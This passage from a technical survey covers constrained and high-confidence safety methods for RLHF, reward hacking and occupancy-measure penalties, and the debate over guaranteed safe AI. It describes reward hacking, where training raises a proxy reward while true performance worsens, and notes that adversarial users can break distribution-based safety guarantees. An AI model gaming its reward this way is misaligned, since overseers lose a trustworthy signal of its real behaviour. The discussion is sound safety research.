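On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of 0, but 9.4% of its responses were still harmful according to the same cost model. RePO did better on every measure, but GPT-4 classified more than a quarter of its responses as unsafe. The GPT-4 evaluation used mostly different prompts, which may explain part of the gap between the two evaluations. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so its figures may understate harm.

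RePO does not reach its own target of no harmful responses. This target is hard to reach because, in the closed form, q gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, for any finite λ. In the example with two answers, the full answer becomes rarer as λ grows but never disappears. Peng and colleagues also warn that strong duality may fail because the Slater condition doesn't hold, as with the cost limits of zero described earlier.

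*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) requires the total safety cost of each response to stay within a budget with probability 1. Its theorem applies to an exactly optimal policy for an enlarged decision process. Chittepu and colleagues mention a less strict option, limiting the whole distribution of costs through stochastic dominance, as Haskell and Jain did for per-step costs.

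### Accepting a model only if it passes a test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test between training and release. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts.
2. Train on the rest against a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its mean.
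3. Sample responses to the held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the expected cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

At a 90% confidence level, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model that exceeds the limit. As with a certificate checker, this holds however badly the training went. With 4,000 held-out prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the measured mean has to be only about 0.2 below the limit for the model to pass.

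In 30 trials at the 90% confidence level, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, but they weren't, because they resampled the same data. In single runs at five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee has three main assumptions. The average cost must be close to normally distributed, but rare, very high costs can prevent this even with thousands of prompts. The cost model must measure harm correctly, since the test uses its scores. Future prompts must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

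The most fragile assumption is that the prompts the model receives in use will have the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose 1% of test prompts lead to answers with a cost of 20, and the rest to answers with a cost of −5. The average cost is −4.75, so the model meets a limit of 0. If the dangerous prompts grow to 25%, the average rises to 1.25 and the model exceeds the limit. Someone who wants harmful answers will send only the dangerous prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that changing language and adversarial users can weaken the guarantee, and leave this to future work.

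### Staying where the score is reliable

A learned reward can be accurate on the reference model's behaviour and wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the learned reward, or proxy, while the true reward gets worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, counters this with a penalty on the difference between occupancy measures, using the chi-squared divergence

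χ² = Σ (x − x_ref)² / x_ref.

A short argument shows why this helps. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let κ > 0 be their correlation there. The proxy then equals κ times the true reward plus √(1 − κ²) times an error with mean 0 and variance 1. Moving from x_ref to x changes the average error by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

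true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √(1 − κ²) √χ² ] / κ.

If κ = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

The same argument, with the sign of the error term reversed, gives an upper bound on true harm in terms of a learned cost. An operator could estimate κ by having people label a sample of the reference model's responses. But when training changes the odds as much as in the earlier example, χ² can be so large that the bound is useless.

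The more common approach limits changes in action probabilities, but small changes can add up. Suppose a robot leaves a safe area for good with probability 0.001 per step, and training raises this to 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time it spends outside rises from 9% to 50%. A penalty on occupancy measures applies directly to that increase.

For a model that only generates text, the two approaches are largely the same. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so summing the KL penalty over tokens gives the KL divergence between response distributions. The difference matters more for an agent that uses tools, because its operator may care how often it reaches certain files or accounts.

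In all of the paper's test environments, training without a penalty led to reward hacking. Occupancy penalties helped in practice but were harder to implement, because a network outputs its action probabilities directly but its occupancy measure must be estimated from runs.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI, and the doubts

The methods above score the text but do not model what people do with it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a broader guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must hold, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. In a constrained MDP, the transition model serves as the world model, the cost limit as the safety specification, and the checker as the verifier.

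The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. It need not describe the whole world, because the necessary detail depends on the specification and the use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn such models, refining their predictions while building a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. It cites research on learning world models with a measurable abstraction error. A proven limit on that error would play the role of e in the earlier bounds.

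Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for a system that deals with people. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. A world model and its verifier would have to cover these errors too, though this is not an argument against formal guarantees.

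Advocates can reply that a sound proof may need surprisingly little detail, as with the fifty machines, where two numbers were enough. Allowing for extra possibilities also protects against errors in the model. But a reader might do almost anything with a piece of text. If the world model allows every reaction, the bound proves nothing, because almost any answer could lead to harm. Someone therefore has to justify leaving some reactions out.

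Specifying the constraint is a separate problem, because no formula defines harmful advice, and the Safe RLHF annotators often disagreed about which answers were safe. A learned cost model makes the constraint precise enough to test, but a proof would then carry over the model's mistakes.

Whether a language model can be given a formal certificate or only a statistical test depends on the task. If a coding agent must never write outside one folder, the specification is exact, the operating system's rules supply the world model, and the certificate is a list of permitted operations. The certificate holds for any prompt and any tokens the network produces, as long as the permission system works as described. It doesn't cover what the code does when someone runs it elsewhere. For an assistant that gives medical advice, nobody has a comparable specification or world model, so a statistical test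 of average cost on held-out prompts is a more realistic goal.
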